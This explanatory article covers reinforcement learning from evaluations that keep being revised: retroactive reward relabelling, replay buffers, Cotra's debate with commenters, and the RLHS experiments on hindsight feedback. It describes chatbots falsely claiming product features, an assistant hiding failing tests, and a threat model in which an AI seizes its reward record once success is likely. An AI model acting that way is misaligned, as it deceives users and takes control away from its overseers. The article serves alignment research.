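# Training AI on evaluations that are revised over time and never become final

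## What does it mean for an evaluation never to become final?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by acting and receiving scores. Over many rounds, actions that earned high scores become more likely and actions that earned low scores become less likely. Normally the score for an action doesn't change once it is recorded. In a different kind of training, the people in charge never treat a score as final. They may look at the same action again next week with better evidence, or next year when they can see its consequences, and train the system on a new score. This lets them correct first impressions, which are often wrong, but it also means that nobody can ever identify the score the system is supposed to be earning.

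A policy is the rule by which the system picks an action in a given situation. For a chatbot, it is the neural network that turns a user's message into a reply. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a single conversation or a game of chess. The reward is the number the system receives for what it did. As Van Roy notes in *Reward Learning* (2025), anyone can write down the reward for chess: 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for everything else. A training update is a small change to the policy's parameters that makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

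Nobody can write such a formula for good advice or a good summary, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people's choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the method into three parts: collecting human preferences between pairs of answers, training a reward model on them, and optimising the policy against that model with a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting version. The reward model is a second network that scores each answer to predict which one a person would prefer. In the version Van Roy describes, the chance that a person picks answer $h$ over answer $h'$ is $\sigma(R(h) - R(h'))$, where $R$ is the total reward the model assigns and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network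 until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

Those choices record what people thought at the time. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) observes that RLHF relies mostly on immediate assessments of single interactions. Such an assessment is partly a forecast. In an example of Van Roy's, a buyer choosing between two cars is also guessing how well each will age. These forecasts can become part of the learned reward. In a 2017 experiment, people compared short clips of play from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Progress up the ladder is therefore valuable as a means of reaching the key. The learned reward didn't distinguish means from ends, and the trained policy climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled there.

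### Verdicts, their limit and the gap

The overseers are the people whose judgment sets the reward, and a verdict is their evaluation of one action at a given time. The successive verdicts on that action are $e_0$, $e_1$, $e_2$ and so on. The action stays the same while the overseers' evidence, thinking time or standards change. A precedent is *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, which proposes that an overseer accumulate information from a system's explanations, so that the function that evaluates the system's actions shifts over time.

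If the successive verdicts converge to a value, that value is the limit verdict, $e_\infty$. This means that for any tolerance, however small, every verdict after some point in the sequence lies within that tolerance of $e_\infty$. The gap is the verdict that the trainer used minus the limit verdict, so a system that learned from the first verdict has a gap of $e_0 - e_\infty$. A positive gap means that the overseers rewarded the action more than they would eventually think it deserved.

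The gap is different from noise. Statisticians tend to see RLHF as estimating a hidden reward function from noisy and varied preferences, which is how *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets up the problem. Random noise averages out when more people rate the same answer, but the gap remains. If a thousand raters read a piece of advice this afternoon, we can estimate $e_0$ very precisely from their ratings, but they will all lack the same evidence about how the advice turned out.

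Ordinary RLHF includes some revision. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes an iterative version, in which developers refine the reward model using the updated language model and further human feedback. The refined reward model may well score old answers differently. But $e_1$ comes from re-examining an old answer to find out whether the first evaluation of it was right, and nobody has done that here.

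### Settled, known to have settled, and right

A sequence of verdicts can converge without anyone being able to tell that it has, and the value it converges to can be wrong.

Formal learning theory is the mathematical study of when a method of inquiry reaches the truth. In a standard example, an inquirer who wants to know whether all ravens are black answers "yes" until a raven of another colour turns up, then answers "no" for good. If all ravens are black, the answer is right from the start and never changes. If some aren't, and the inquirer eventually sees one, the answer changes once. In both cases the inquirer settles on the truth but may never be certain of having reached it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* borrows William James's phrase "no bell tolls" to describe this lack of certainty.

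A verdict is final when the overseers know that no revision will follow. In the raven case, "no" can become final, because one sound sighting of a white raven settles the matter. "Yes" can be true and never be revised, but it never becomes final. Some verdicts on AI systems look similar. "This code contains no backdoor" stays open to revision however many audits the code passes, whereas one demonstrated backdoor would seem to settle the question.

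The auditor's sighting of a backdoor might itself be a mistake. *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda on how machines could learn what they ought to do, holds that there is no type of feedback we can perfectly trust. People will mislabel a few examples of good and bad behaviour, and they do not perfectly endorse their own reactions. A related essay, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, concludes that no evidence about what a system should do can count as absolute, and that feedback has to remain open to reinterpretation because people's biases can be systematic. If so, somebody might later withdraw even the auditor's report of a backdoor.

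Overseers can make a verdict final by decree, as a legal system does when the appeals run out. Ending revisions after a year makes the verdicts converge and lets everyone see that they have, but it doesn't make the final verdict any more likely to be correct.

Waiting for verdicts to settle does not by itself make them correct. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) addresses the concern that human evaluators may form incorrect beliefs about what an AI did in a complex task. Suppose an AI research assistant invents a source, and nothing the overseers ever read exposes the invention. Their verdicts on its work may settle within a week and stay much too high for decades, because verdicts can stop changing when the relevant evidence never turns up. The gap measures distance from the overseers' eventual verdict, which may be wrong, so a gap of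 zero is compatible with a badly mistaken reward.

### One piece of advice over a year

Suppose an AI system advises the owner of a small firm to move her staff's pensions to a new provider, and overseers rate the advice from 0 to 1. That day, they give it 0.8 because it is clear and seems sensible. After a week's review, in which an accountant checks the provider's fees, they lower the rating to 0.5. A year later, they raise it to 0.6 because the fund has done a little better than the accountant feared. The pensions have another twenty years to run, so the rating remains open to revision.

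| Date | Verdict | What the trainer knows | What the trainer does not know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The day itself | $e_0 = 0.8$ | How the advice strikes a competent reader | The size of the gap, or whether it is positive or negative |
| One week | $e_1 = 0.5$ | The first rating was 0.3 above the reviewed one | Whether the review overcorrected |
| One year | $e_2 = 0.6$ | The review was 0.1 below the one-year rating | Whether 0.6 will stand |

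The trainer can compute every revision exactly but none of the gaps. If there is a limit at all, it lies somewhere between 0 and 1, so the gap on the first rating lies between −0.2 and 0.8. The trainer knew that much on the first day, and neither the review nor the year's experience strictly rules out any part of the range. The verdicts may have already settled at 0.6, though nobody can know this. The gap would then be 0.2 for the first rating, −0.1 for the review and zero for the current rating. Or the fund may run into trouble in its ninth year and the verdicts may settle at 0.3. The gaps would then be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Later verdicts are therefore not always closer to the limit, since in this case the one-week review was closer than the one-year rating.

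Experience with other files can make some values more probable than others. If the overseers have a thousand older cases of financial advice, and their verdicts rarely moved by more than 0.05 after the first year, then 0.6 is a reasonable guess. It is still a guess, because the older files are open too, and ten-year-old cases can't show what tends to happen in year twenty.

These differences can matter to training more than their size suggests. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each reward with an average for similar situations, and push the policy towards an action only if its reward beats that average. Say the average is 0.65. On the first day the advice stands 0.15 above it, and the update makes such advice more likely. A week later the same conversation stands 0.15 below the average, and an update on the new rating would make such advice *less* likely. At one year it is 0.05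 below, which gives a push in the same direction as the week's review but a third as strong. (The average would itself move if the overseers revised their other files. What counts is how far this verdict fell relative to its neighbours.)

### When the limit cannot serve as a target

A trainer who aims at $e_\infty$ and treats every earlier verdict as an approximation to it can fail in at least three ways.

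The verdicts may never settle. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to disregard that and order fast food. She could keep changing her mind every month. Likewise, the rating of the pension advice could alternate between 0.5 and 0.6 for ever, as the overseers hear each new argument and then its rebuttal. In that case the rating never converges, so the gap has no value, not even an unknown one. The trainer could use the average, 0.55, but that would be a new target and would need its own defence, because the overseers never concluded that the advice was worth 0.55.

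The verdicts may also settle on a value that depends on the order of the evidence. One reviewer reads the pension provider's critics first, grows suspicious, and reads the defence in that light. A colleague reads the same documents in the opposite order and ends up content. One settles at 0.3 and the other at 0.7. Carroll and colleagues work out a related example in detail. They add an index $\theta$ to the reward function for the evaluator's state of mind, so that the same event can earn different rewards. Their character Bob has two such states, and no policy is optimal by the standards of both. In his natural state, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a believer, and he scores showing them at −100. As a believer, he wants to see them always, even if he were to stop believing, and he scores showing them at 100.

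The AI decides what Bob sees and can therefore steer his verdict, so his case is not purely about the order of evidence. But it does show that "what Bob would eventually conclude" can refer to two different targets. The natural Bob may seem the obvious one to listen to in this story, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics also fits a story in which the AI's influence looks welcome. The formal structure alone therefore cannot determine which Bob has authority.

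Finally, the verdicts may settle on the right value too late for anyone to use it. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study forecasting when the wait for an answer has no upper bound and some answers may never arrive. In one example, forecasters make one prediction about a first coin flip before they see it, ten about a second, a hundred about a third, and so on. They eventually see every flip, but they make a million predictions about the seventh before they see it. Some of the standard guarantees about learning fail under delays of this kind.

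Late verdicts cause a further problem for training. In the simple policy gradient method that *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes, a model's answers can be used for only one update, because the update changes the model that produced them. If a verdict on the pension advice arrives after a year, many updates will have changed the model since it gave that advice.

### Four schemes for training on later verdicts

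Four schemes try to bring later verdicts into training, and they differ in which verdict the system learns from.

- Retroactive relabelling replaces the reward on record for a past action and trains on the new value. At any date the system learns from the latest verdict available, which for the pension advice means 0.8 at first, then 0.5, then 0.6.
- Feedback after reflection or hindsight holds the rating back until the evaluator has thought for longer or has seen consequences, which may be real or simulated; in the scheme of Liang and colleagues, a language model simulates how a shopper's purchase turns out before the evaluator rates the chatbot's advice. The system learns from one later verdict, such as the 0.5 of the week's review, and never from $e_0$.
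- With delayed outcomes, the trainer waits for the event that the advice was about and trains on the verdict that the overseers hold then, $e_n$ for some possibly large $n$. Until that date a provisional reward, typically a forecast of $e_n$, has to stand in for it.
- An idealized-judgment target defines the reward as what the overseers would conclude under conditions that never fully obtain, in the way that Judy, the arbiter in *Of arguments and wagers*, could decide a dispute over the minimum wage for herself if she had the disputants' background knowledge and as much time as they have spent on it. The target is a limit verdict, though a hypothetical one, and because nobody observes it the system in practice learns from an estimate.

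## How are rewards rewritten after the fact, and what does rewriting select for?

Retroactive relabelling lets a trainer start before anyone has a well-informed verdict. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI safety funding at Open Philanthropy, described the procedure in online discussions collected as *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*. The trainer rewards the system at once with a best guess and keeps editing that reward as more information comes in, so a usable reward exists at every moment. Spelled out, it goes like this:

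1. The system acts. The trainer stores the request, the answer, and the probability that the system gave to that answer.
2. The overseers give a first verdict, $e_0$, and the trainer updates the policy on it.
3. Later the overseers learn something. An audit finds an error, say, or a plan works out better than they expected. They replace $e_0$ on the record with $e_1$.
4. The trainer trains again on the same action, using the new value.
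5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat whenever new information turns up.

Cotra expects developers to edit rewards after the fact by default, not just to punish misconduct. Slightly better evaluations of everything would make a system more capable and help it pass most tests of its behaviour. Peter McCluskey, another participant, had guessed that a company in a hurry would prefer quick training, which would leave the system short-sighted. Cotra replied that a company can avoid this trade-off by training at full speed on its best guess and editing the rewards later, because the edits still teach long-range planning. McCluskey granted that this might make a system care about outcomes months away.

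Step 4 is the hard one. Changing a number in a database is quick, but by then the model has already learned from the old number.

### Why the first update stays in the model

Suppose a coding assistant can fix a certain kind of bug with a quick patch or with a careful rewrite. Let $p$ be the probability that it chooses the patch, and let a single parameter $\theta$ control it through $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, changes the parameter after each patch by

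$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\,(1-p),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\alpha$ is the step size and $1-p$ is the slope of $\log p$ with respect to $\theta$. Take $\alpha = 1$, which is far larger than anyone would use in practice but keeps the numbers visible.

The assistant starts at $\theta = 0$, so it is equally likely to patch or rewrite. It patches, the tests pass, and the overseers give +1. This raises $\theta$ to 0.5 and $p$ to 0.622. A week later, the overseers discover that the patch corrupted some customer records, and they correct the reward to −0.5.

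To replace the original reward of +1 with −0.5, the trainer has to apply the difference between them, which is −1.5. Training on the same record again with −0.5 leaves the assistant at $p = 0.577$, still favouring the patch, because it doesn't remove the effect of the original +1.

| What the trainer does | $\theta$ | $p$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains on +1 | 0.500 | 0.622 |
| Trains on +1, then on −0.5 | 0.311 | 0.577 |
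| Trains on +1, then applies −1.5 with the present slope | −0.066 | 0.483 |
| Trains on +1, then applies −1.5 with the original slope | −0.250 | 0.438 |
| Trains on −0.5 from the outset | −0.250 | 0.438 |

So the trainer can undo the update exactly if somebody kept the original slope and no other updates followed. In real training, many updates follow. Each starts from a model that the +1 has already changed, so it would have been a little different without the +1. Subtracting the first step leaves those differences in place.

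The first update also changes which data the trainer collects. If the assistant handles a thousand more bugs of this kind during the week, with $p$ held at 0.622, it will patch about 622 of them. An assistant that had received −0.5 at the start would have patched about 438. The trainer therefore ends the week with about 185 more records of patches and 185 fewer records of rewrites. The overseers can re-rate the extra patches, but they can't rate the missing rewrites, because the assistant never wrote them. The first update therefore still affects the data gathered since then, even after someone has corrected every reward in the file.

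### Going back, or correcting from here

The most thorough repair is to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the mistaken update, and run the training again with the corrected reward. This removes the +1's effect on the parameters, including its effect through later updates, but all the training since the checkpoint has to be repeated. That may be tolerable for a verdict that arrives after a week. Overseers who revised their files at the end of every month, and retrained from January each time, would have rerun 78 months of training by the end of December (1 + 2 + … + 12), and they would have to continue after that because no verdict is final.

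Replaying also leaves open which data to use. If the trainer reuses the old answers, they still come from the wrongly rewarded model, with its 185 extra patches. If the replayed model produces new answers, the overseers must judge them from scratch, and customers can't repeat the conversations they had last March.

A correcting update to the present model is much cheaper. The trainer keeps the model as it is and takes a step on the old answer with its new reward, or with the difference. One such step costs about as much as any other training step on one answer. The difficulty, again, is that policy-gradient methods assume that the current model wrote the answer. The usual remedy is an importance weight, which *PR2* (2026) writes as

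$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[w_\theta(x,y)\,R(x,y)\big], \qquad w_\theta(x,y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), and $R$ is the reward. The weight $w$ is the current model's probability of giving that answer divided by the probability under the model that originally gave it. The assistant chose the patch when its probability $p$ was 0.5. That probability is now 0.622, so the weight is $0.622 / 0.5 \approx 1.24$.

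The weight matters a lot when the new reward is negative. Suppose the trainer repeatedly replays the patch record at −0.5 without the weight. As the patch gets less likely, the slope $1-p$ grows, so each pass pushes harder than the last. The push grows from −0.189 on the first pass to −0.475 at $p = 0.05$, and it never fades. With the weight, which has fallen to 0.1 by then, the push is about −0.048 and fades towards zero. In a one-parameter model, leaving out the weight only drives the patch's probability towards zero, but a language model's parameters all serve many purposes, so pushing indefinitely against one old text can damage other behaviour.

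*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) mainly addresses the problem of these negatively rewarded old answers. One of its experiments trained Llama 3 8B, a small open language model, on school mathematics problems using data that became increasingly out of date relative to the model. The plain REINFORCE update substantially reduced accuracy. With PPO, a widely used method that limits how far each update can move the policy, the model stopped improving.

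The importance weight is also a problem because it is a product over every token, so small differences compound. If the present model gives each token of a 500-token answer just 1% more probability than the old model did, the weight is about 145. With 1% less, it is below 1/150. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), a method for training models that reason about video, clips the weights so that large ones can't destabilise training once the policy has moved substantially, but clipping makes the weights inexact. Corrections to year-old answers, the kind that late verdicts concern, will therefore tend to be either unstable or inexact.

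The first update doesn't necessarily do permanent harm. If the assistant still tries both options fairly often, enough further training on corrected rewards will undo the effect of the early ones. But if the early rewards drove $p$ to 0.999 before anyone noticed the corrupted records, evidence that rewriting is better accumulates very slowly, because the assistant rewrites only one bug in a thousand.

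### Relabelling everything in store

A trainer can also keep all past experience in a store, called a replay buffer, and rewrite every reward in it whenever the standard of evaluation changes. The best-known example is *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which trained simulated robots from people's preferences between short clips of movement. A reward model learned from those preferences and changed each time people compared a new batch of clips. Earlier work had dealt with the changing reward by training only on fresh experience, which is wasteful. Reusing old experience avoids that waste, but the stored rewards come from outdated versions of the reward model, which could make learning unstable. *PEBBLE* therefore relabels the entire buffer after every update to the reward model, a step that takes up one line of its algorithm.

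This works because of how the underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic, uses its records. Part of the system, the critic, estimates the total future reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It learns by shrinking the squared error

$$\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \bar V(s')\big)^2,$$

where $Q$ is the estimate, $r$ is the stored reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\bar V$ is the estimated value of being there, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A record that a certain push of the leg led from $s$ to $s'$ remains true whichever version of the policy made the push. Only $r$ goes out of date, and the relabelling replaces it. The critic then relearns its estimates from the new values, and the policy shifts towards the actions that now look best. The cost is the storage, plus one pass of the reward model over the whole buffer per revision.

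Lee and colleagues tested the method with a scripted teacher, a program that generated preferences from the true task reward, which the robot never saw. On three walking and running tasks, with 1,400 preferences, PEBBLE matched the same algorithm trained directly on the true reward. The rival method, which used only fresh experience, fell short of its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 preferences. Lee and colleagues also trained a four-legged walker with and without relabelling, and found that relabelling significantly improved performance.

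PEBBLE is good evidence that a learner can still learn when all its past experience is re-scored many times, but it is weaker evidence about revised judgments. The scripted teacher used one fixed standard throughout, and the algorithm only added preferences and never withdrew any. Only the reward model's estimate of that standard changed. Overseers who discover that their earlier judgments were wrong would have to correct the preferences and retrain the reward model on them before relabelling any experience.

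In PEBBLE, the robot spends 10,000 timesteps exploring before the teacher gives any feedback, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This experience goes into the buffer and is later relabelled using the learned reward model. Because no early verdict shaped it, the relabelled buffer covers more than the behaviour that the first reward models favoured. Lee and colleagues added this phase to give the teacher more varied clips to compare, but a trainer who expected to revise verdicts would also want it for the broader coverage.

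### Stored answers in language-model training

Replay buffers have since spread to language models, mostly to save computing power. *RePO* (2025) stores earlier answers to each prompt and trains on them alongside new ones, partly because the model learns nothing from a batch of new answers with identical rewards. The method learns from differences in reward within a batch. *Buffer Matters* (2026) replays past samples when training models to reason, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. These rewards don't need revising if the answer key is reliable.

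Two other uses look more like reassessments of past results. *Replay What Matters* (2026) deals with unlearning, which means training a model to stop producing certain material. It stores groups of answers whose average reward was low early in training and later uses them for extra updates, but it selects them by their original rewards. *Video-FLAIR* keeps up to 4,096 entries that record how hard or important each prompt proved to be, and adds a bonus of at most 0.15 to the reward when the same prompt recurs. That is close to the reverse of retroactive relabelling, since an old record changes the reward for a new answer.

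The word "relabelling" can mislead, because it can mean changing the goal rather than reassessing the attempt. In hindsight experience replay, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes it, the trainer relabels a failed attempt with the goal it actually achieved. If a robot misses the cup but hits the plate, the attempt becomes a successful example of hitting the plate. The reward changes, but nobody has reconsidered how well the robot did at reaching the cup.

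The same survey gives three purposes for training language models on old data: reusing demonstrations from stronger models, learning more stably from stale answers, and replaying good answers from earlier rounds. It doesn't list revising the verdicts on old answers as a purpose. It reports that current approaches still rely mainly on fresh answers, probably because the huge number of possible outputs, rare rewards and long tasks make it hard to estimate values from old ones. The methods needed for PEBBLE-style relabelling therefore exist for language models, but applying them to year-old answers would raise problems that they have only partly solved.

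### What training on edited rewards favours

Cotra is concerned about what happens if developers do make it work. Her post *Without specific countermeasures* describes a hypothetical company that trains a very capable system on human feedback across many tasks, taking only obvious safety measures. When staff catch the system misbehaving, they go back and give the episode a large negative reward. In the comments, Cotra extended the point to every kind of edit, arguing that if overseers can revise any reward at any later date, gradient descent will favour systems whose actions have high rewards after the edits, however good or bad those actions looked at first. The post refers to the reward that remains once all the revisions are over, a point that never arrives if evaluations never become final.

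To illustrate how much this can change, suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the coding assistant has three ways to handle a difficult job (the numbers here are invented).

| Option | First verdict | What happens later | Average after edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conceal a failing test | 0.9 | An audit finds it 30% of the time and the reward becomes −1 | 0.33 |
| Fix what it can and report the rest | 0.4 | No change | 0.40 |
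| Restructure the code, with no visible benefit yet | 0.2 | The benefit appears 80% of the time and the reward becomes 0.8 | 0.68 |

Training on first verdicts favours concealment, but the edits completely reverse the order, so training on edited verdicts favours the slow restructuring. Cotra counts this as an advantage. A system trained this way has less reason to manipulate the person in front of it, because other people may audit the work more carefully later. It also has reason to accept a poor first verdict when a better one is likely to follow.

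But the system has a fourth option, taking control of the record. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $q$, in which case the system sets its own reward to 1, and otherwise the overseers catch it and set the reward to −1. The average reward is $2q - 1$, which exceeds 0.68 once $q$ exceeds 0.84. If the overseers raise the penalty for a failed attempt to −10, the threshold moves to about 0.97. A harsher penalty can push it as close to 1 as they like, but it can't remove the option, because nobody can apply the penalty after a successful attempt. A system that followed this arithmetic would behave well until its chances of success were very good. That is why Cotra thinks that punishing warning signs would select for patience. The essay *the case for satiating cheaply satisfied ai preferences* calls the basic mechanism of takeover in her post a ratchet.

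Carl Shulman, commenting on the same post, added that retroactive editing undermines myopia, a safety property that some researchers hope for. A myopic system cares only about the reward for its current task, so it would have no reason to plan for the distant future. But if the reward for a ten-minute task can change years later, even a myopic system has a reason to care who controls the record then. If the system can overwrite the record, the learning process also becomes riggable, meaning that its expected result depends on the system's policy.

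### Does the argument need a system that wants reward?

The commenter Not Relevant objected that people do much the same thing without any of these consequences. When we find out that we made a bad mistake, we think worse of what we did, but we don't start plotting to control the record. In Not Relevant's view, Cotra had assumed a system that values reward for its own sake. A system could instead have learned to value what reward usually accompanied in training, such as not hurting people, and editing its rewards would then get it nothing it cared about. Not Relevant agreed that a system that did value reward itself would act as Cotra described.

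Cotra replied that thinking worse of an action in a situation has functionally the same effect as changing its reward. In the patch example, the two push in the same direction but by different amounts, and her point depends only on the direction. Either way, the lesson comes from something the overseers noticed long after the action, so it still pushes the system towards caring about the longer run. She also denied that the system has to value reward for its own sake. It might value something that high reward leads to, such as more copies of itself, or a distant goal that it can pursue only if it is still around. Each correction could work by making the system care slightly more about its long-run reward or one of these consequences.

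Not Relevant was convinced by the argument that systems would come to value things over longer periods, but not yet that their goals would differ from a long-term version of making people happy. A system with that goal might have little use for a falsified record.

Another commenter, cfoster0, pointed out that a system can't consult its reward when it decides what to do, because the reward comes afterwards and may not even have a definite value yet. Training may instead attach the system's motives to features of the situation that are available at that moment, such as an opponent's king being in check. Retroactive relabelling strengthens this point, since the recorded value may stay open to change for years. Cotra had said that her claim was about behaviour. She was agnostic about what the system values, and held only that training would select for working out how to get the most reward over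 always doing the nice thing. The commenter TurnTrout disputed this and asked where that selection would come from, since designers would hardly discard an impressive system for missing a reward once. TurnTrout also pointed out that neuroscientists who know how to stimulate the brain's reward system don't do it to themselves. Cotra replied that she meant selection by gradient descent, not by designers.

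A correcting update uses the situation, the action and the revised reward, but not the reason the reward changed. When overseers lower the reward for concealing a test failure, the system could be learning not to conceal failures at all, or only not to conceal those an audit will find. Either lesson produces the same behavior wherever audits work, so overseers can't tell the two apart from records of working audits.

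The three effects Cotra describes therefore don't have equal support. Edited records will contain cases where fooling the first evaluator turned out badly and cases where patience was rewarded, so training on them will reinforce honesty towards that evaluator and patience fairly reliably. They will normally contain no case of a system seizing the record and benefiting from it. Unless an attempt has already succeeded during training, a system would develop a disposition to seize control only by learning something like "get a high reward after edits" and generalising it to a situation unlike any in its history. That is a real possibility, and more worrying in a system that understands how its own training works, but the editing procedure alone doesn't show that it will happen.

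The same reasoning limits how far ahead a system can learn to look from the edits. If the longest delay so far between an action and its revised verdict is one year, systems have been trained only on edits made within a year of the action. Cotra writes that an edit might come at "some arbitrary future point". A system might extend the lesson that far on its own, or it might learn to care only about roughly the first year.

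## Does feedback given after reflection or hindsight train better behaviour?

A mistaken update is so hard to undo that a trainer might prefer to wait for the rating the evaluator gives after reflection or with hindsight.

In experiments with shopping chatbots, one trained on first impressions learned to claim that products had features they lacked, and people who used one trained on later ratings regretted far fewer purchases. But hindsight was easy in those experiments, because a product either had the feature or didn't, and the buyer found out at once. It is much less clear that slower, more ambiguous outcomes, or reflection alone, would work as well.

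### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). In one of their examples, a simulated customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. Sets A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Set B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't give the resolution. Only the chatbot can read the listings. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer chose B. The customer would rate the chatbot highly at that moment, because B seems like a bargain.

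The chatbot has influenced the forecast behind this rating. The foresight value expresses this:

$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H(\cdot \mid z^H)}\big[EU(s, z^H; \theta^H)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world after the conversation, including B's real resolution. The customer's state of mind is $z^H$, and $\theta^H$ is what the customer wants. $EU$ is the total satisfaction expected from then on, with later satisfaction counting for less. The average is over $b^H$, the customer's beliefs about the world. The chatbot's words change $z^H$, which changes $b^H$, so a false claim can raise the rating.

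The hindsight value takes the state of the world from somewhere else:

$$\overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\big[EU(s, z^H; \theta^H)\big].$$

$P^W$ gives the probabilities that a simulator assigns to states of the world, based on its own information $z^W$. The simulator is a language model, and the trainer can keep the conversation out of its prompt. The customer's state of mind still appears inside the brackets because it determines what the customer buys, but it no longer affects how the purchase turns out.

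In training, the chatbot gives advice, the customer makes a decision, and the simulator supplies the outcome. The evaluator says which of two such episodes was better only after seeing their outcomes. These comparisons train the chatbot in the usual way, through either a reward model and PPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't need a separate reward model.

### How an inaccurate simulator can still help

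Suppose that set B lacks 8K, that a satisfied buyer gives +1 and a disappointed one −1, and that the simulator is wrong about any given set 20% of the time (these numbers are invented). If the chatbot lies and the customer buys B, the simulator reveals the lack of 8K 80% of the time, so the average reward is −0.6. If the chatbot tells the truth and the customer buys C, the average reward is +0.6. In general, with an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the average reward is $-(1-2\varepsilon)$ for lying and $+(1-2\varepsilon)$ for telling the truth. Honesty therefore earns a higher average reward as long as the simulator is right more than half the time.

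That calculation holds only if the simulator's errors are independent of what the chatbot says. If the simulator had access to the conversation and treated the chatbot's lie as true, the lie would earn +1 again. Liang and colleagues therefore insist on keeping the simulator separate from the chatbot, so that the chatbot can't affect the simulator's errors and has no incentive to distort them.

But the chatbot might still learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose the simulator wrongly treats all of one brand's cheap sets as 8K. Every customer the chatbot persuades to buy one will then look satisfied, but to persuade them, it has to say that the sets have 8K. Training would reward this false claim, even though the simulator never saw the conversation. Random errors only weaken the lesson, but systematic ones can reverse it for some products, and a more capable chatbot would presumably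 be better at finding them.

### What happened in training

Liang and colleagues built three settings in which a chatbot advises people on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Every scenario offers three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, both small open models, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B acted as both the simulated person and the simulator. For each setting they collected 11,000 comparisons and set aside 10,000 of them for training.

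They scored the results by true utility. A customer who buys something without the required feature scores −1, and one who buys nothing scores 0. Otherwise the score is the lowest price at which the feature was available, divided by the price paid. Buying set C scores 1, and buying set A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

For Llama-2-7B trained with PPO on the shopping task, the results were as follows, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

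| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback achieved nearly perfect satisfaction but did its customers serious harm, leaving them worse off than if they had bought nothing. Training on hindsight feedback instead produced a modest benefit of 0.18, compared with 0 for buying nothing. (The average can't reach 1 because in some scenarios no product qualifies.) The last row is the most direct evidence on inaccurate simulators. The small model simulated outcomes less accurately than the large one but still produced most of the improvement.

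Training on immediate feedback ended at −0.51 with DPO, compared with −0.71 with PPO. PPO keeps generating and scoring new answers during training, which may make it better at finding what pleases the evaluator. Llama-3-8B showed the same gap between satisfaction and utility in the restaurant and course settings.

Some of the effect carried over to tasks outside the training data. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on shopping data alone raised its question-answering accuracy on TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, from 0.41 to 0.52 with hindsight feedback and lowered it to 0.38 with immediate feedback. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, changed much less. The measure of how far answers shifted with the user's preferences went from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight feedback and to 0.700 with immediate feedback.

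### Testing the chatbots on people

A language model acted as the customer in all of this. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and one on hindsight. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used one version and ten used the other. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

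| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row shows why ordinary feedback failed. People rated the two chatbots almost identically before they knew the outcome, so a trainer who looked only at $e_0$ would have seen nothing wrong. Learning the outcome lowered the rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback by 1.09 points and left the hindsight version's almost unchanged. People's first ratings correlated significantly with how well the purchase served them only for the hindsight version.

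The statistics are a little weaker than they look. The test comparing the later ratings gave $p = 4 \times 10^{-8}$, but people in the same scenario received answers generated in advance, so they weren't fully independent tests of the chatbot. The real sample size is closer to ten, the number of scenarios. Liang and colleagues plotted each scenario separately and report that the hindsight version consistently did better. If it won all ten, that would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries, so the result still looks solid for this task.

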